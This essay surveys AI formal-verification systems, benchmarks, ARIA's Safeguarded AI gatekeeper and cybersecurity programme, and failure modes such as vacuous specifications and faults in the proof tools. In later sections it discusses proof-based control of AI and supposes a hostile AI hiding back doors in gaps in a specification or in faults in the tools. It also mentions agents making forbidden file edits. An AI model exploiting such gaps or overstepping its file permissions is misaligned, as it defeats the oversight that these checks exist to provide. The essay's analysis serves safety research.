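Kimina-Prover is the clearest evidence against transfer from mathematics to code. It was the best open model of its kind on MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, yet it solved only 34 of the VERINA entries. Grind, an automatic proof command in Lean that uses no language model, solved 33. But Kimina-Prover had one attempt and no feedback from Lean, whereas the agents could read error messages and try again. The researchers think this feedback explains much of the gap.

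Aristotle is evidence that a system trained on mathematics can handle programs. It came close to Claude Code overall and did slightly better on the advanced VERINA entries. The comparison can't show whether the mathematics helped, because Harmonic began with a pretrained language model that had presumably already seen plenty of code. A proper test would compare the same model's results on the same programs before and after its training in mathematics.

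These benchmarks also contain the software that most resembles mathematics: short functions written in Lean itself, with no processor or compiler to model. In *VeriBench*, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticise both benchmarks for scoring subtasks in isolation, when a coding agent has to work out from the source code what to prove.

Aristotle's lead over a general model looks small on code closer to everyday software. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports that Aristotle solved 69% of VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 software verification tasks, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% and the company's own prover, Aleph, solved 94%. These figures come from a competitor that wants to sell Aleph, and both Aristotle and Gemini have newer versions. Still, Aleph's score suggests that specialising can help, even if specialising in mathematics is not enough.

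So the ability to find proofs seems to carry over from mathematics to code, at least for short programs. Software verification also needs specifications and a model of the language or processor, which training on theorems doesn't provide. Reuters has reported Harmonic's expansion into software and chip design. That will be a much harder test than VERINA, because Harmonic's engineers or customers will have to supply the specifications and the model themselves.

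### Competition from general laboratories

Customers have less reason to pay a specialist if general models can write proofs equally well. In 2025, the CLEVER benchmark still seemed too hard for general models. For each problem, a system must turn an English description into a specification, prove that this is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the program and prove that it meets the reference. The best method completed one of the 161 problems.

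A year later, Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59, with more time and better tools. Errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. The researchers found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 cases the reference required "the input is valid *and* the output is right", which no program can satisfy when the input is invalid. It should have required "*if* the input is valid, the output is right".

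Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible entries when working from its own specifications. Claude itself judged whether those specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected its reasoning and found it reliable. Proof alone was a poor way to find the faulty references, since Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them.

Anthropic researchers then had Claude write the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community project to formalize it since 2024, and people expected the work to take years. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Lean's main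 mathematical library.

The model was general-purpose, not a specialised prover. A person gave it only occasional instructions about which parts to do first. The agents formalized a known proof, following a published version of Wiles's argument, whereas AxiomProver's research papers contain new results. This gives the specialists only a limited advantage, because Anthropic says Claude has also produced new results and often formalizes them as it works.

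The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, an open platform from a group at Columbia University, which keeps a map of the theorems still to be proved and lets agents find and reuse earlier results. This success and Numina-Lean-Agent's lead over plain Claude Code both suggest that good tools around a general model can matter as much as the model. Small companies like Harmonic and Axiom can build such tools, but they may have to compete with university groups that give theirs away. Numina's developers say that their agent, built on general models, has also solved all twelve Putnam problems.

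Google DeepMind's work on Signal is the strongest challenge in software. Signal's protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become private again after keys are stolen.

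AI helped translate these goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled instructions for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those lines are three times the length of seL4's original C code, although the processor description can be reused for other programs.

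The work took four weeks, according to a press account quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). It found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs, which is good evidence that the specifications can catch at least some real flaws. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the proof concerns a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, so it doesn't cover the whole library, let alone the app.

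Even so, these theorems cover what Signal's users want from it, not only whether it crashes. They are a more demanding demonstration of software verification than either company's VERINA score.

Harmonic defends its approach mainly by arguing that making AI truthful calls for formal systems as well as statistics. This approach set it apart in 2025, when OpenAI and DeepMind submitted Olympiad solutions in ordinary language. It no longer does, because the same Lean kernel checks Anthropic's, DeepMind's and Harmonic's proofs and provides the same guarantee for each.

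None of the laboratories' large projects directly compared their systems with the current Aristotle or AxiomProver, and either might have done well. But a specialist now needs an advantage beyond finding proofs. It could be cheaper, know more about a customer's chips or code, or be better at working out what to prove. Harmonic is also trying to influence how people measure progress. Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced an open benchmark with the American Institute of Mathematics, for which working mathematicians choose the problems. The benchmark starts with more than 50 problems in number theory, so it won't show whether Aristotle can verify a customer's software.

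## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and how far proof can make AI safe

Theorem, Harmonic and Axiom prove things about an AI's output. Safeguarded AI began with the bolder aim of proving how an AI in charge of something like a power grid would behave. Dalrymple set out this aim in ARIA's first thesis for the programme, in 2024.

Developers test an AI by giving it a list of questions or paying skilled people to provoke it into doing something dangerous, but users will try prompts that nobody tested. Dalrymple therefore wanted a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit under every plausible starting condition.

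### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's "gatekeeper" lets an AI act only when there is a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, names the three parts such a system needs: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

For a power grid, the world model is a mathematical description of everything relevant to supplying power reliably, such as how demand varies, what batteries and rooftop solar panels can supply, and how equipment fails. It has to allow for uncertain events whether or not their probability is known. It may also need to connect to other models, such as a model of an epidemic, since a lockdown changes demand.

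The specification states what counts as safe in that model. The thesis gives a specimen, which in words is:

```
P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control
  who would have escaped harm if the AI did nothing) < 1/10,000
```

To evaluate this, the model runs the same events twice, once with the AI in control and once with it doing nothing. An AI that never acts passes, like the empty list in the sorting example, because the two runs are identical. The gatekeeper therefore also needs a specification of success at the task, which the thesis calls for. For a grid, "doing nothing" presumably has to mean leaving the existing control system in charge, because a grid with no control would soon fail and almost any AI would look safe by comparison.

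The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. One option is to prove this for the whole AI before anyone switches it on. Another is to check each action as it comes, with a simple backup controller standing by:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as discharging a large battery.
2. The verifier tries to prove that, after this action, the backup controller could still very probably bring the grid to a safe state.
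3. If the proof succeeds in time, the action goes ahead.
4. If it fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. The check on the previous action has already shown that it can recover.

This is a proof by induction over actions instead of list items. The backup controller doesn't have to run the grid cheaply or well, so it can be much simpler than the AI.

The guarantee then depends on the world model and the specification, which people have to audit. Dalrymple planned to limit the AIs that help write them to roughly human ability, so that people could follow their work. The AIs that search for proofs could be far more capable, because a small checker would reject any invalid proofs.

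He also hoped to change the incentives for building AI. He calculated that if gatekeepers could make it safe to use superhuman AI within 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestrained AI, rival governments and companies might find it rational to agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The design suits some tasks much better than others. The thesis calls for applications that scientists already understand and whose outcomes they can predict in principle, such as power grids and supply chains. A general-purpose assistant doesn't meet those criteria, because nobody has a mathematical model of what its millions of users will do with its answers.

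A later revision by ARIA weakened the guarantee even on paper, by also accepting methods whose risk estimates are sure to become correct only as the computation runs indefinitely. Such an estimate may be very useful, but it isn't a proven limit on the risk when someone has to decide whether to let the AI act.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million to adapt frontier models to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could be proved safe. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained why ARIA would not award the grant. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would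 probably select no one. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately, and they did.

The large proofs of 2026 suggest that Dalrymple was right about proof search. Within a year, general models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind were proving properties of real software without ARIA's help. But those proofs cover only code, while the cancelled team was also supposed to work on models of physical systems and on neural networks that control such systems.

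ARIA then dropped its plan for a second round of grants for physical applications such as power grids, for a more pessimistic reason. The grants were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general chat service. That made sense only if developers might hold back their most dangerous models, and ARIA concluded that they would not. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so even a perfectly safe grid controller doesn't stop an attacker who uses a different AI.

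In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under the thesis, the £18 million goes to general tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme's main safety aim has therefore shifted from restraining powerful AI to making software that powerful AI can't break into.

This change can be easy to miss because the names of the programme's parts have changed meaning. In 2024, "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning and "Technical Area 3" meant applications, but in Ammann's thesis "Technical Area 2" means applications. ARIA has cancelled the machine learning Technical Area 2 and is funding new projects in the applications one.

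Some of the original research continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams at Oxford, Birmingham and elsewhere working on the theory of proving properties of AI controllers and uncertain systems. Ammann's thesis also keeps controllers with verified backups as a possible later application.

### The cybersecurity projects and their red team

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. It planned to give three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify the software. A separate "Red Team" would get £2–3 million to try to break it.

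ARIA argues that this is a good place to start because an attack over a network is only a sequence of bits. If a proof shows that a program stays within its specification for every possible sequence, and the specification rules out everything harmful, then no sequence an attacker sends can cause harm. A decade ago, an American military research programme called HACMS tried this on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and its verified components withstood sustained attack.

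The argument leaves out phishing, bribed employees, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks through software alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

One of ARIA's suggested targets shows what a useful specification might contain. Many companies connect their laptops and servers through WireGuard, which creates encrypted tunnels between them. A separate program, the control plane, decides which devices may connect to which. The theorem to prove would be that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines that company policy allows, and that this remains true when keys change or a device loses its permission. The proof would assume that the list of identities is accurate. If nobody tells the system that an employee has left, it will still let the former employee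 in, even though the theorem holds.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building and proving, the Red Team attacks for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The Red Team can watch the work throughout, so it doesn't need to spend its week learning how the system works.

In its first thesis, the programme criticised red-teaming for giving little assurance, but the Red Team now has a narrower job. Because the proof covers everything in the specification, the team only looks for what was left out. A week without a successful attack is still only modest evidence that nothing is missing.

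By December ARIA was funding eight projects, including one on containing AI agents. In its call, ARIA had expected the Red Team to deal with three to five Blue Teams at once, so each system may get less attention than planned unless ARIA has enlarged the Red Team or staggered the work. More projects may follow. The deadline for the next round was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and ARIA was still inviting applications on its funding page in early December.

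ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and wants the Red Team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record. Those reports could become some of the best evidence about verified software, because they would show how often attackers still compromise systems that have valid proofs.

### Specifications that are wrong or empty

A failed proof usually reveals when a specification is too strong, as it did for the 23 false statements in VERINA. There is no such warning when a specification is too weak, and the proof may even be easier.

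*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high verification score can be misleading. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes a postcondition stating what a function must achieve, such as "the result is the largest number in the list". The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a standard set of simple programming tasks, using the prompts from an earlier AI system, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts.

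However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification.

Claude was following the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either, so these figures don't mean that it usually avoids writing real specifications. The researchers also point out that a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate specification. Most of the programs were probably fine, since 92.6% of the attempts passed the ordinary tests. But anyone who heard "99.1% verified" would have thought the proofs provided assurance that came almost entirely from the tests.

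An automatic check can find missing postconditions in less than a hundredth of a second. The researchers built it into their system, so every verified component had to refer to its specification. Of the fully verified Rust programs the system produced, 11.48% on one benchmark and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from errors in the tests or in translating Dafny into Rust, but a weak specification can easily cause them too. For example, if the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result is not negative, a program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass verification.

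The best defence is to test the specification by giving it wrong answers and seeing whether it rejects them. Vempaty and colleagues ran this check and others on 1,316 programs that had already passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed. So even when AI writes a correct program and a valid proof, the specification is often too poor for the proof to show that the program is correct.

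Contradictory assumptions can also make a theorem empty, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI translation of a mathematical result that seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language. But its assumptions contradicted one another, and the reviewers noticed only when they examined the proof. The researchers now replace the conclusion with a meaningless one and run the proof again. If it still works, the proof never depended on the original conclusion. The researchers stress that none of their checks is perfect.

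These checks make it much harder for an empty specification to go unnoticed in ordinary code. They help less with a gatekeeper, because nobody has a set of hidden tests for rare blackouts. ARIA's answer is to compare the real grid with the world model while the AI is running and raise an alarm when they differ. This should catch a model that has gradually become outdated, but it may miss one that is accurate on normal days and wrong about a rare storm that could cause a blackout.

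### Faults in the proof tools

Proof tools can be wrong even when the specification is perfect. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that fits in a screenshot.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. When asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` command relies on compiled code, and so did the proof of Harmonic's VERINA counterexample. Trail of Bits used both versions of the function to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which Fermat's theorem follows immediately.

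The firm stresses that the kernel was not at fault. It correctly checked a proof that included the false result as an extra assumption, so a second, independent kernel would probably not have helped. But anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen `native_decide` among them. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days.

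The simple, practical response is to ban the command in important proofs, or at least to check the list of assumptions. But AI makes such faults more worrying, because a system that searches millions of possible proofs may come across one by accident and use it. Trail of Bits found this fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. ARIA expects AI to put constant pressure on proof checkers and has invited teams to verify the checkers themselves.

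### Faults in the code around a proof

Verified programs also run alongside code that nobody has verified. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested the Lean version of zlib. It removed the proofs so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzz tests over about 19 hours.

It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, but the program can write far more than that. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger the fault.

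Claude also crashed the library's ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, by giving it a file with an impossibly large stated size.

Both faults lay outside the proofs, and the verified code survived an attack that most C libraries would struggle to withstand. That supports some optimism about verification, but attackers can still exploit the parts without a proof, so users need to know exactly what the proofs cover.

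Developers can extend proofs to cover more of the system, including its compiled instructions, as the RISC-V and Signal proofs do. They will always have to trust something unproven, but it can be small enough for experts to examine.

### Verified software and verified AI

A proof that a program is correct holds even if the AI that wrote the program was careless or hostile. A hostile AI could hide a back door only in something the specification doesn't cover, or in a fault in the tools. This makes proof unusually valuable for using the work of an AI that nobody fully trusts.

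But the theorem is about the program, and proving how an AI will behave requires a theorem about the AI itself. This is mathematically possible because a neural network is a very large function, but some requirements are easier to state than others. One can require that a small change to an image not change the AI's answer, because this involves only inputs and outputs. Physical safety also requires a world model. Nobody has defined honesty, or doing what a person really meant, precisely enough to prove that an AI meets the definition.

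Containment is a useful compromise. A team could prove that a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, never lets anything inside it change files outside. The proof would cover only ordinary software, but the sandbox would limit any AI inside it, however clever or badly behaved. Such a sandbox would have stopped some of the forbidden edits that Sosso and colleagues saw, if the protected files were outside it. It wouldn't stop an AI from misusing anything it is allowed to use, and a useful agent needs many permissions.

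Theorem and Axiom claim only to verify what an AI produces. Harmonic's published results are about proofs and programs, although its promise of "fundamentally safe" models sounds like a claim about how the models behave.

ARIA is the only one of the four with a worked-out plan for proving how an AI will behave. It still funds research on the theory, but its newest grants are for software. Ammann does not assume that proof removes the need for trustworthy AI. Her thesis leaves open how much AI systems that are not reliably aligned with human intentions can help with verification, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
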